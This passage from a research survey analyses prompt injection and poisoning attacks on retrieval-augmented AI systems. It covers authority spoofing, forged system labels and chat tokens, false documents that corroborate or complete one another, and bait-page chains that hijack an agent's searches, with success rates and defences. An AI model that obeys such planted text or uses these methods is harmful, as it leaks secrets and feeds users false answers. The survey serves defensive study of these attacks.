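This is good evidence that text from public sites can reach commercial systems, but the test was only a pilot with a single profile, and its conditions were easy. Nobody else had written about this person, so $s_k$ was presumably very low, and no genuine page contradicted the profile. A false return period for a well-known shop would have to compete with the shop's own website.

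Choi and colleagues did include genuine competition in their offline experiments. They used the passages a system displays to infer what phrasing its retriever ranks highly, then wrote false passages in that style. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the share of replies containing the correct answer fell from 48–58%, depending on the retriever, to 15–17%. The paper also reports attack success rates of 82–84%, but these count any reply that lacks the correct answer when at least one planted text was retrieved. GPT-4o missed about half the answers without an attack, so the fall in accuracy is the better measure.

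### Attempts on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 instructions.

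In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites, although research papers assume that outsiders plant them. Only 2% came from users, for instance in comments, and most of the rest were in contributed content such as job postings. Many operators wanted to keep AI crawlers from copying their pages or to find out whether a visitor was a machine. More than half of all the instructions were meant to make the model produce nonsense or otherwise corrupt its output, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

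Authority spoofing was already present. One site had 541 copies of an instruction for the model to treat the site's pages as the authoritative source on their subject and trust no other.

About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, fields that a web server sends before the page. A loader that keeps only the text of a page would discard them, so they would never enter a RAG corpus. Khodayari and colleagues also gave pages with planted instructions to 13 models in 5,200 trials. When the models received plain text, they obeyed in at most 8% of trials, and smaller models were the most vulnerable. They obeyed in between 0.2% and 1.1% of trials when the input kept the page's structure. These rates cover only the second stage, since the models always received the page. They are much lower than the rates in the email tests, probably in part because most of the instructions on the web were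 crude.

Google reached a similar conclusion from its own scan of Common Crawl. It found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts by site owners to deter AI agents, and few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods in published research. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number.

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a collection of examples from live websites. They included hidden text meant to make an AI agent send $5,000, delete files or reveal a password-like key. Several used authority spoofing, with forged system labels, a ban on answering that supposedly came from a copyright owner, or a string made to look like an AI company's internal control code.

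Others look more like jokes. The page with the copyright ban included an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another included an instruction to use the word "cows" in its summary. Sewani describes an attack chain that ends with the agent taking a real action, but reports no case of an agent doing so and no victim. The ten examples are evidence that people are planting such text, and that some of them want it to do damage.

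All three searches started from known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, so they would miss a page that contains only a false statement. For example, none of the counts would include a planted web page that gives the shop's return period as 10 days. The counts are therefore almost no help in estimating how common corpus poisoning without instructions is.

### Companies that ask to be trusted

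Microsoft (2026) described a more commercial form of authority spoofing. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. Typically, the prompt was embedded in a button offering to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and legal services, and free tools for making such buttons were available online.

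These prompts arrive as the user's own message after a click, so unlike planted documents, they don't have to get past a retriever. In the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues described, a user's message outranks search results, so a model that follows it should be more likely to obey this text than a sentence on a web page. The prompts become relevant to retrieval later, if the assistant saves the preference and then favours that company's pages among its search results. Microsoft adds that many of these sites have comment sections or forums, so an assistant that trusts the site might also trust whatever strangers post there.

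The count covers attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many users clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. It says that the effect varied between products and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves on a biased investment recommendation, are hypothetical.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability from 2025, came closer to a serious breach. Chang and colleagues cite it as a real-world case in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. A listing there records a weakness in a product, which is stronger evidence than a test on a research dataset, but it doesn't show that anyone used the weakness in a criminal attack.

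## 2026: Forged labels and official notices

Sewani found forged system labels on live websites, but this doesn't show whether a claim of authority makes a model more likely to comply. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested this, mostly with attackers who want the model to take an action or disclose a value rather than give a false answer. One of them also tested a meaningless label in place of the forged one, a control that the AuthChain tests lacked.

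### Claims in prose and claims in formatting

Suppose two people want the shop's assistant to rely on a false page about returns. One starts the page with a claim that head office has approved it, to give the model a reason to accept the page. The other adds a line that looks like the labels the software puts in front of each chunk, such as "Source: customer service team. Status: verified", so that part of the page seems to have been written by the software.

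*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026) presents PIAtlas, a classification of prompt injections. Each of its six classes covers a part of the injected text that an attacker can change without changing the request. Authority claimed in ordinary prose is **social engineering**, because it changes the model's reason to comply. Authority imitated through tags, control tokens, data fields or fake tool results is **structural spoofing**, because it changes where the text seems to come from. One text can do both, as in an attack from AgentDojo, a set of tests for tool-using agents, where the attacker claims in prose to be the user and also puts the message inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model.

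The two kinds of claim need different defences. Methods that separate instructions from data, such as Spotlighting and StruQ, target structural spoofing. They can't establish whether head office approved a page, so the system has to verify that claim outside the prompt, which is one of the remedies Damianakis and Psounis list for social engineering. Their classification covers only requests or instructions to the model, so it leaves out the shop's false notice, which just gives a return period. Such a notice could still use either kind of claim.

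To measure how common each class is, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack templates. 4,663 came from 13 published benchmarks, and 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant. One of the researchers labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed closely. Structural spoofing appeared in 35% of the benchmark templates and 76% of the contest templates, and social engineering appeared in 29% and 67%.

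People who could adapt to a defence evidently relied on false sources much more than benchmark designers did. The percentages overstate how common authority spoofing was, though, because social engineering also includes appeals to emotion and urgency. They also include failed attempts, and very few contest entries succeeded.

### Forged turns in an email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which each entry was an email to a simulated user. The user's assistant ran on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini and either summarised recent emails or searched the mailbox to answer a question. An entry succeeded if it reached the model, got past the defences and made the assistant send a particular message the user had not asked for. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which of these steps each entry had passed, but never saw the assistant's reply.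 The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Of 370,724 submissions, 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded.

The top teams often forged the chat template's control tokens. Copies of these tokens inside an email can make it look to the model as if the email has ended and the user has made a new request. One team reported that the tokens significantly raised its success rate. Some teams also added invented conversations in which the assistant had already discussed the email and was reporting its progress.

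The organisers removed special tokens from submissions in a second phase, in March and April 2025. One team switched to strings that resembled the tokens. Another used ordinary tags naming the user and imitated the output format of the language model that checked emails for attacks. Only 306 of 90,916 submissions succeeded (0.3%), but the organisers had strengthened several defences at once, so the token filter's share of the improvement is unknown. Filtering out all text that reads like a new turn is much harder than deleting exact copies of a control token, and Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

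The teams described their own strategies, and the organisers did not measure how much forged roles helped across all submissions. Their data does show a trade-off between getting the assistant to act and avoiding detection. In the main phase, entries that the detectors missed made the assistant use its email tool about 4% of the time (7,200 of 180,000), compared with about 19% (34,000 of 183,000) for entries that the detectors caught.

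A later version of the paper adds work done outside the contest. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 families of strategy, and the term "authority spoofing" appears in the resulting list. They did not check the families by hand or label the contest's 208,095 unique prompts with them, so the list can't be used to count the participants who used authority spoofing. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new attacks based on the list, of which 18% worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

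Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed contest attacks on models that the contest had not included. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and about 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. These rates aren't comparable with the contest's 0.8%, because they count any unauthorised use of the email tool, whereas a contest entry also had to evade the defences and send the right text to the right address.

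### A message from the organisers

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, use the name "authority spoofing" for an attack written entirely in prose. Their benchmark, from August 2026, has a model read a long document and make a decision about it:

| Task | Who the planted text claims to be | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Review a research paper | The conference's organisers | A rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 |
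| Screen a CV | A hiring manager | A decision that the candidate is qualified |
| Review a code change | A senior engineer | Approval |
| Summarise an email thread | An IT administrator | A summary containing the attacker's link |

For each task, GPT-5 generated 100 documents. The researchers compared authority spoofing with five simpler attacks on eight models. The most elaborate of the five, the combined attack, says that the task is complete and tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. These are the success rates on OpenAI's models:

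| Task | GPT-4o, combined attack | GPT-4o, authority spoofing | GPT-4.1, combined attack | GPT-4.1, authority spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 56% | 82% | 60% | 79% |
| CV screening | 18% | 76% | 29% | 98% |
| Email summary | 3% | 69% | 2% | 68% |
| Code review | 34% | 89% | 41% | 86% |

Without an attack, the models produced the attacker's preferred result at most 5% of the time, except in code review, where both approved 27% of the changes. Newer models were vulnerable too. On GPT-5.6, authority spoofing produced the attacker's preferred result 61% of the time, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack.

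It is much less clear that the claim of authority caused the difference. In the paper-review task, the combined attack is about 20 words long and the authority text about 130. Besides claiming to come from the conference chair, the longer text praises the paper, cites two invented awards, says that the paper's weaknesses will be fixed, demands the high rating three times, and warns that any other score will make the review invalid. Liu and colleagues did not test an equally long text with the same praise and threats but no named authority.

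Authority spoofing's advantage also nearly disappeared on real documents, such as rejected conference papers and emails from the Enron archive. Both attacks succeeded every time on papers and code. Authority spoofing succeeded 100% of the time on emails, compared with 93% for the other attack, and 42% of the time on CVs, compared with 40%. The high success rates on papers, code and emails left little room for a difference between the attacks.

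Liu and colleagues then tested defences against authority spoofing. Warnings, delimiters and repeating the task after the document left the attack's success rate at 90% or higher on every task. PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the injected passage, lowered it to between 32% and 56%. Detectors tended either to miss attacks or to flag harmless documents. One based on the DeBERTa language model missed every attack, and one based on DistilBERT flagged every harmless document.

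MetaSecAlign, one of the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, also failed here, but only with long documents. The attack never succeeded against the defence's 8-billion-parameter version when the model received only a paper's abstract and the planted text. It succeeded 2% of the time when the researchers added two sections of the paper, and 78% with the full paper. The 78% is probably a mistake, because it equals the average over all four tasks and the result listed separately for paper review is 100%. If so, the effect of length is even greater. Liu and colleagues gave the model whole documents and did not test retrieval. The shop's assistant receives a few short chunks, which is closer to the abstract than to the full paper, so a trained defence may work better there.

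### A label that gives no order

The forged labels in Zhu's single-author preprint of June 2026 imitate what the paper calls control signals, the text that an application uses to govern the model, such as a disclosure policy or a trust rating. Unlike all of the attacks above, they contain no instruction.

Suppose a supplier's refund code appears in one of the shop's archived support tickets, and the developer has told the assistant never to reveal such codes. A customer adds a comment to the ticket containing the line "Quote policy: exact". Later, a clerk asks the assistant for the exact line about the refund. The assistant may mistake the comment for the shop's own policy and quote the code, even though the comment doesn't tell it to do anything.

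Zhu's attacker can only write retrievable text and has no help from the user. The user asks for a piece of configuration text, and the retrieved text contains a made-up value that looks like a password or key. The system prompt forbids the model to reveal it. A reply counts as unsafe if it contains all or part of the value. The effect of a forged label is its **lift**,

$$\mathrm{Lift}=U_{\text{label}}-U_{\text{baseline}}$$

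where *U* is the share of unsafe replies. The baseline keeps the same model, request, document and safety instruction but leaves out the forged label. If a model reveals the value 10% of the time without the label and 35% of the time with it, the lift is 25 percentage points. Most conditions had 200 trials.

This disclosure may be of limited use to an attacker. The model reveals the value to the user who asked, so the attacker still needs a way to obtain it from the response. In the retrieval tests, the forged label and the secret also seem to have been in the same document, so an attacker who could add the label could probably already read the secret. The shop's customer is an exception if the ticket system accepts comments from customers but hides the staff's notes from them.

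The wording of the user's request strongly affected whether models disclosed the secret. Models often answered requests for a diagnosis or summary without including it, but when the user pressed for an exact copy, forged labels raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's disclosure rate from 0.5% to 28%.

### Forged labels against commands

Zhu compared the labels with ordinary injected commands on six models, with the same secret and the same requests. The table gives the average rate of unsafe disclosure for each kind of attack, with the most effective version in brackets:

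| Model | Commands | Forged labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.0% (33.0%) | 20.5% (30.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.1% (89.5%) | 87.5% (92.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3% (98.5%) | 89.3% (99.0%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.8% (92.0%) | 96.7% (98.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% (0.5%) | 1.2% (1.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 13.3% (28.0%) | 5.0% (14.0%) |

A high disclosure rate doesn't necessarily mean the attack worked. GLM-4.7 revealed the secret nearly every time even without a forged label, so a label could hardly raise the rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash also had a high baseline, and its average lift was about 30 points. GPT-5.5 almost never revealed the secret. For these reasons, Zhu does not average the results across the six models and relies mostly on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5, whose baselines left some room for the rate to rise.

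The labels contained no command words and were shorter on average than the commands. They still produced most of the commands' lift on DeepSeek V4 Pro and slightly more lift than the commands on Qwen3.5. This is fairly good evidence that an attack can work without a command, but it doesn't show that the appearance of authority caused the effect. In the same experiment, a plain permission to quote the text, with no words about authority or verification, had a lift of 17.5 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with an average of 20.5 for the forged labels. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the plain permission had a lift of 36 points, compared with 30 for the labels. Much of the effect may therefore come from telling the model that quoting is allowed, regardless of who appears to give permission.

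Detectors were much worse at catching the labels. Zhu ran two prompt injection detectors, listed as DeepSeek and Gemini, over the attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and counted the trials in which the detector missed the text and the model also revealed the secret:

| Detector | Attack | Caught | Missed, and secret revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Forged labels | 2.0% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek | Commands | 72.9% | 7.1% |
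| Gemini | Forged labels | 68.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini | Commands | 100% | 0% |

Commands were the stronger attack on this model without a detector, but forged labels were stronger with either detector in place. In the email contest, the entries that got past the detectors tended to be weaker, whereas the labels lost almost none of their effectiveness against the DeepSeek detector. A detector trained to look for orders has little to detect in "source status: verified", and a company's genuine documents may contain the same phrase. The Gemini detector caught about two-thirds of the labels, so the weakness varies between detectors. Zhu doesn't report how often either detector flagged harmless documents.

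### Which labels worked

If any extra line near the secret raised disclosure, the wording of the label wouldn't matter. Zhu tested this on Qwen3.5 with labels of several kinds, including a meaningless one and one that forbade quotation:

| Label in the document | Unsafe disclosure |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 68.0% |
| Disclosure is allowed | 91.5% |
| Administrator's runbook (a set of operating instructions) | 85.5% |
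| Trusted reference | 83.5% |
| Meaningless label | 69.0% |
| Do not quote | 67.0% |

The meaningless label made almost no difference, so the effect of the other labels came from their content. The administrator and trusted-reference labels, which claim a status, raised disclosure by 15 to 18 points. This is better evidence for an effect of claimed authority than the AuthChain and *LongPIBench* results, in which the claim came with other persuasive text. Explicit permission had a larger effect, as one might expect from the test of plain permission. The label that forbade quotation gave no protection on Qwen3.5, which suggests that labels affected the model more when they favoured the user's request.

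On Gemini 3.1 Pro Low, nearly all the labels left disclosure at 0% or 1%. The exception was an "official note", at 13.5%.

To work, a forged label has to reach the prompt together with the secret. In Zhu's tests with embedding-based search, labels raised disclosure on DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0% to as much as 47%. With BM25 keyword search and documents chunked into paragraphs, the highest rate was 3%. Zhu suggests that chunking often separated the label from the sensitive line. In the shop example, the retriever might return the staff's note with the refund code but leave out the customer's comment.

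The comparison doesn't isolate chunking, because the search method changed too. The retrieved chunks may also have sometimes lacked the sensitive line itself. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, disclosure without any label was 100% with embedding search and 69.5% with BM25. Small chunks are a weak defence anyway, because an attacker who can edit the document could repeat the label beside every paragraph.

### Who seems to have written the label

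The interpretation in the paper is that the model mistakes the document's claim for the application's own policy. To test it, Zhu kept the secret, the request and the meaning of the authority claim the same and changed where the claim appeared:

| Where the claim appeared | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 0% | 0% |
| In text written by the system | 15.0% | 87.0% |
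| In the document, as its own label | 25.0% | 0% |
| In the document, as a quotation | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral label in place of the claim | 0.5% | 0% |
| Label forbidding disclosure in place of the claim | 0% | 0% |

On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same words raised disclosure to 25% as a label but had no effect as a quotation, so the presence of words such as "official" can't by itself explain the result. Gemini revealed the secret when the claim came from the system but not when it came from a document, which is roughly what a developer would want. It would still be at risk if the surrounding software copied a document's description of itself into the system's labels. For example, a loader could read a "status" field from a wiki page and print it above the chunk.

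The DeepSeek result doesn't fit the interpretation perfectly. The document's label was more effective than a real system label, at 25% against 15%, but the two should have been about equally effective if the model had mistaken one for the other. The document's label may have been closer to the secret, or the model may have taken it as the owner's permission to quote the page. The experiment shows that placement changes behaviour, but Zhu did not examine the model's internal states and makes no claim about how the effect arises.

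The Gemini result is also less certain than the table suggests. In one test with a LangChain-style retrieval system, Gemini disclosed nothing in 200 trials of each forged label. Zhu then repeated the test to study redaction, apparently with the same model, labels and retrieval, and an official label led to disclosure in 29% of trials and a label permitting disclosure in 22.5%. The difference between 0 and 58 disclosures in 200 trials can't plausibly be due to chance, and Zhu doesn't explain it. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave similar results both times. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it would be unwise to assume that Gemini resists authority claims in documents.

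### Keeping labels and documents apart

**Channel separation** means keeping the system's instructions and labels apart from retrieved text, and telling the model that retrieved text cannot set policy. In Zhu's version, the prompt classes any labels, policies or claims about sources inside a document as data only. With this rule, the developer's message to the shop's assistant would cover "Quote policy: exact" in the customer's comment, even though the comment gives no order.

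Zhu compared this with other prompt layouts on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Spotlighting-style and StruQ-style layouts only imitate those methods, and the StruQ-style one was tested without StruQ's training.

| Prompt layout | Average disclosure under attack |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.7% |
| General warning about untrusted text | 13.2% |
| Spotlighting-style delimiters | 4.0% |
| StruQ-style separation of instructions and data | 0% |
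| Channel separation | 0.2% |

In a separate check on the same model, channel separation reduced disclosure from 31.6% to 0.1% for commands and from 19.0% to 0.2% for forged labels. A general warning was much less reliable. It helped somewhat on DeepSeek V4 Pro but raised average disclosure on Qwen3.5 from 85.4% to 93.5%. Zhu suggests that the warning may have drawn the model's attention to the sensitive text.

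Channel separation worked much better on some models than on others. With the embedding search, it reduced disclosure on Qwen3.5 from a high of 98% to 20.5%, but disclosure was still 75.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 91.5% on GLM-4.7. Both of those models had revealed the secret at least 90% of the time without a forged label, so they were already failing to follow the developer's instruction to keep it private. Another instruction about what documents may do was unlikely to fix that.

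All the layouts were tested against a fixed set of attacks. Nobody has tried to write labels that defeat channel separation, the way Nasr and colleagues wrote attacks to defeat Spotlighting and StruQ.

Redaction doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Zhu left the search unchanged but replaced the secret with a placeholder before the text reached the model. Disclosure fell to 0% on both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini, including in the run where Gemini had revealed the secret in up to 29% of trials. The test was easy because the software was given the exact string to remove. A real system would have to detect secrets it hadn't been given in advance, and a supplier's refund code may look like an order number.

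Redaction also can't prevent false answers. The assistant has to read a return period to give one, so the software can't remove the "10 days" on the false page without first identifying the figure as wrong. Zhu measured only whether models revealed secrets, so the effect of channel separation on false answers is unknown.

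## 2026: Documents that support, complete or call up one another

Most of the attacks described so far need only one planted document, but someone who can add one page to the shop's wiki can usually add several. Planted pages can work together in three ways, which differ in what happens when one of the pages fails to reach the model:

| Relation | Planted pages in the shop's wiki | If one page is missing |
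|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Three pages each give kettles a 10-day return period | The other two still give 10 days |
| Completion | One page puts kettles in returns class B, another gives class B 10 days | The model can't work out the false answer |
| Calling up | One page sends the model to look up Notice 12, which gives 10 days | The trail ends before the false answer |

Suppose that each planted page has an 80% chance of reaching the model, independently of the others. With three corroborating pages, the chance that at least one reaches the model is $1-0.2^3=99.2\%$. The chance that all the pages reach it is $0.8^2=64\%$ for two pages that complete each other and $0.8^4\approx 41\%$ for a trail of four. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an attacker can word all the pages to match the same question, so these figures probably exaggerate the difficulty.

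### Five pages that agree

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread a false claim across five documents so that no single one looks like an attack. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and had Llama 3 8B write five short paragraphs in a neutral reference style. Each paragraph had to include the question's main terms and leave out the correct answer.

A setting called the benign ratio fixes how much of each paragraph is harmless. If a paragraph has *L* words and the benign ratio is *b*, the attacker has about

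$$w=(1-b)\,L$$

words for the false claim. With the default ratio of 0.8 and a target length of 120 words, that is 24 words, or between 19 and 29 once a 20% tolerance is added.

Each paragraph also has its own rhetorical role. In the shop's wiki, the five pages might look like this:

- **Selective framing:** a page on small appliances dwells on how soon the shop needs them back.
- **Semantic bridging:** a page connects kettle returns with something else that has a ten-day limit, such as a supplier's inspection period.
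- **Boundary blurring:** a page leaves it unclear which of several time limits counts as the return period.
- **Presupposition:** a page reminds staff to print the returns label before the ten days run out.
- **Light claim insertion:** a page briefly gives the return period for kettles as 10 days.

None of these pages cites another. The model has to notice for itself that they point the same way.

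Pereira and colleagues tested the attack on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They used 108 combinations of dataset, retriever, number of passages retrieved, number of databases, number of poisoned databases, and model. They then used regression to estimate the effect of each setting while holding the others constant.

The attack success rate here is the share of replies that the planted evidence manipulated. It rose by 7.6 percentage points when the system retrieved five passages instead of two, and by 8.8 points when it used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It was 6.4 points lower with a retriever that follows links between documents than with keyword search.

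Adding a second, clean database lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points, and poisoning that database as well raised it by 11.0. A system with two poisoned databases was therefore only about 2.6 points worse off than a system with one. The second database was a copy of the first, so it contained no new evidence. When clean, it probably helped because the extra copies of genuine passages took up places in the results, or because the model gave weight to repeated text even when it was true.

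Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack works by accumulating weak signals. The effect of retrieving more passages fits this, but may have a simpler explanation. One of the five pages states the false answer outright, and a longer list of results is more likely to include it. Their retrieval measures record whether any planted document was retrieved and how highly it ranked, but not how many reached the model together. Planting only the most explicit page would have tested the conclusion directly. They also didn't vary the benign ratio, so it isn't clear how thinly an attacker could spread the claim before the attack stopped working.

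To measure how blatant the documents were, the researchers scored every sentence for signs of poisoning, such as a direct statement of the false answer, instructions to the model or unsupported claims to be official. Most of the text scored as normal, a much larger share than in an ordinary poisoning attack. But the scoring requires both the correct answer and the attacker's false one, which a defender normally wouldn't have. The result therefore shows that the documents were subtler, but not whether a working detector would have missed them.

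### A correction to the accounts

Planted documents can also reinforce one another's claim that the genuine document is wrong. In *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a small test published in March 2026, a practitioner with the username aminerj added three planted documents to a collection of five company documents. The genuine documents put the company's revenue at $24.7 million. The planted documents referred to one another, called that figure an error, and presented the false figure as a correction that the finance chief had approved and the board had verified.

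The attack succeeded 95% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model had the genuine figure in its prompt and still gave the false one. The genuine document was a plain financial summary and made no claim to authority.

aminerj describes the five-document collection as the best case for the attacker, since planted papers in a mature collection would face far more competition. It is also hard to tell how much the second and third papers added. *DenialRAG*'s passages often succeeded alone by naming the correct answer and explaining it away, and these papers did much the same. Running the test with one planted paper, and then with three that agreed without mentioning one another, would separate the effects of denial, agreement and cross-reference.

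Planting three papers together made them easier to detect, because they arrived at the same time and had very similar embeddings. Checking for unusual embeddings when documents entered the collection cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 20%, while stricter wording in the prompt only reduced it to 85%. An attacker who added the papers weeks apart and varied their contents might do better, but would have to keep the story consistent across them.

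### A conclusion that no page states

Corroboration attacks usually need at least one page that states or strongly suggests the false answer. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the answer between two documents and relies on the model to combine them, so neither document has to state or strongly suggest it.

In one of their examples, the question is which country won the 2018 football World Cup. The correct answer is France, but the attacker wants the model to answer Argentina. The first planted document, called the attribute document, gives Argentina as the winner of the 2016 Olympic tournament. The second, called the bridge document, states that the same country won both competitions. Neither document names Argentina as the World Cup winner, but a model that accepts both will infer it.

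Write *t* for the thing the user asks about, *p* for the stand-in that the attacker chooses, *v* for the fact in question and $a^*$ for the false answer. The model's inference is then

$$v(p)=a^*\ \text{ and }\ v(t)=v(p)\ \Longrightarrow\ v(t)=a^*$$

In the shop's wiki, one page might give coffee makers a 10-day return period, and another might state that kettles and coffee makers have the same period. Neither page would directly contradict the genuine page, which gives kettles 30 days. If the first page were true, the only false sentence on the wiki would be the one saying the periods are the same, which contains no number.

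Zhang and colleagues put the user's question at the start of both documents and repeat its keywords at the end, so that the retriever finds the documents. They also add a short suffix to each. The suffix on the attribute document presents the statement as the authoritative record, which is authority spoofing. The suffix on the bridge document is often closer to an instruction to the model to treat the two things as identical.

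The attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on 88% of questions from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO when two of the ten retrieved documents were planted. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two texts, succeeded on 32%, 76% and 51%. The researchers counted any reply that contained the false answer or a paraphrase of it as a success. Human readers who checked the replies found similar rates, so probably few replies mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

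### What the suffixes added

The two-document inference accounts for only part of this success. Zhang and colleagues also tested the documents without suffixes and with simpler ways of choosing them. The table averages their results over GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4 Fast:

| Suffixes | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60% | 34% |
| Picked at random from a prepared list | 52% | 63% | 35% |
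| One optimised pair for all questions | 57% | 58% | 29% |
| Optimised pair, then adjusted for each question | 84% | 88% | 82% |

Even without a suffix, and with only two planted documents among ten, the inference misled the models on between a third and three-fifths of the questions. This is good evidence that a split payload can work when no document states the false answer.

Randomly chosen suffixes, which still claimed official status or equated the two things, added one to seven points. The optimised pair took about 4,000 queries to the target system to find, yet it beat random suffixes only on Natural Questions and did worse on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Nearly all the improvement came from the last step, in which the attacker tries up to 25 variants per question and stops at the first that works.

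Those retries inflate the headline figures, which count an attack as successful if at least one of 25 variants worked. The other attacks in the comparison don't appear to have been retried in the same way. An attacker also needs access to the assistant to know which variant worked. A supplier who can edit a web page that the shop indexes, but can't query the assistant, would probably get results no better than those in the first three rows.

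Zhang and colleagues then put the retrieved passages through five filters. These are the attack success rates with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Filter | What it looks for | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88% | 90% | 83% |
| AVFilter | Passages that draw unusually high attention from the model | 72% | 75% | 60% |
| FilterRAG | Passages that overuse the question's words | 41% | 15% | 57% |
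| MIS | Passages that contradict the others | 57% | 79% | 76% |
| RAGForensics | Passages that a language model judges likely to mislead | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 29% | 24% | 42% |

The paper also reports a bypass rate of 18% to 90%, the share of attacks that worked without a filter and still worked with one. This rate doesn't measure how often a filter detected the planted documents, because an attack can fail after a filter removes only one of the two.

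MIS was among the weaker filters here, which makes sense if neither planted document contradicts the genuine ones. RAGDefender did best overall, probably because both planted documents contain the same question and keywords. An attacker could try to make the two documents less alike, but that might make them less likely to be retrieved.

Larger models were generally easier to mislead. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 88% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' stronger reasoning, since a model can't be misled by an inference it fails to make. This is plausible, but larger models also follow instructions better, and some of the suffixes are instructions. Comparing models without the suffixes would be more informative, but the three models tested that way were all fairly capable.

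### Sending the search elsewhere

Both of these attacks work only if one search finds the planted documents. With agentic retrieval, one planted page can instead direct the model to look for the next, as Greshake and colleagues' hidden comment did in 2023.

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *The RAG Paradox*, extends the idea to agents that search many times before they answer. Such an agent is harder to attack because it can recover from one bad page. In one example, the user asks whether two plants are both orchids. When the attacker's page makes a false claim about the first plant, the agent notes the conflicting information and still looks up the second plant as planned.

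KidnapRAG uses three kinds of planted page to stop the agent from returning to the question:

1. The attacker asks the target question and notes the searches that the product displays while it works.
2. For each search, the attacker writes **bait** pages that begin with the search's own words. They claim that a term in the question is invalid or means something else, and recommend a search for an invented name.
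3. That search finds a **chain-link** page, which gives a reason to continue and another invented name to look up. There can be several of these.
4. The last page contains the text that the attacker wants in the answer.

A bait page in the shop's wiki might claim that kettles no longer have a return period of their own and that staff should consult Notice 12. Notice 12 would refer to an annex, and the annex would give a return period of 10 days. Nobody else has written about Notice 12 or its annex, so those two pages have no competition in the search results. The invented person in the tests of ChatGPT and Perplexity had the same advantage.

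The attacker can write the chain-link pages and the last page once and reuse them for any question. In the main experiments, the last page told the agent to output a fixed harmful phrase, so the results measure whether the agent obeys an instruction. The agent might be more or less likely to accept a plausible false answer, such as 10 days.

Choi and colleagues tested two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, each with two open models. The questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, datasets that require facts from several documents. KidnapRAG succeeded between 23% and 78% of the time. The other attacks in the main comparison had the same number of planted documents and the same help with retrieval, but succeeded at most 46% of the time with ReAct and 10% with WebThinker.

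The ablation shows how much of this came from the sequence of pages. In one version, the researchers merged all the planted content into a single document:

| Version of the attack | ReAct with Qwen2.5-32B (HotpotQA / MuSiQue / 2WikiMultihopQA) | WebThinker with QwQ-32B (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 39% / 66% / 54% | 51% / 57% / 46% |
| Everything in one document | 12% / 41% / 22% | 6% / 25% / 8% |
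| No chain-link pages | 28% / 54% / 54% | 19% / 32% / 36% |
| No bait pages | 21% / 30% / 23% | 9% / 33% / 13% |
| No last page | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The attack succeeded far less often when the same content was in one merged document instead of separate pages. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that a relation between planted documents can have an effect beyond that of their content.

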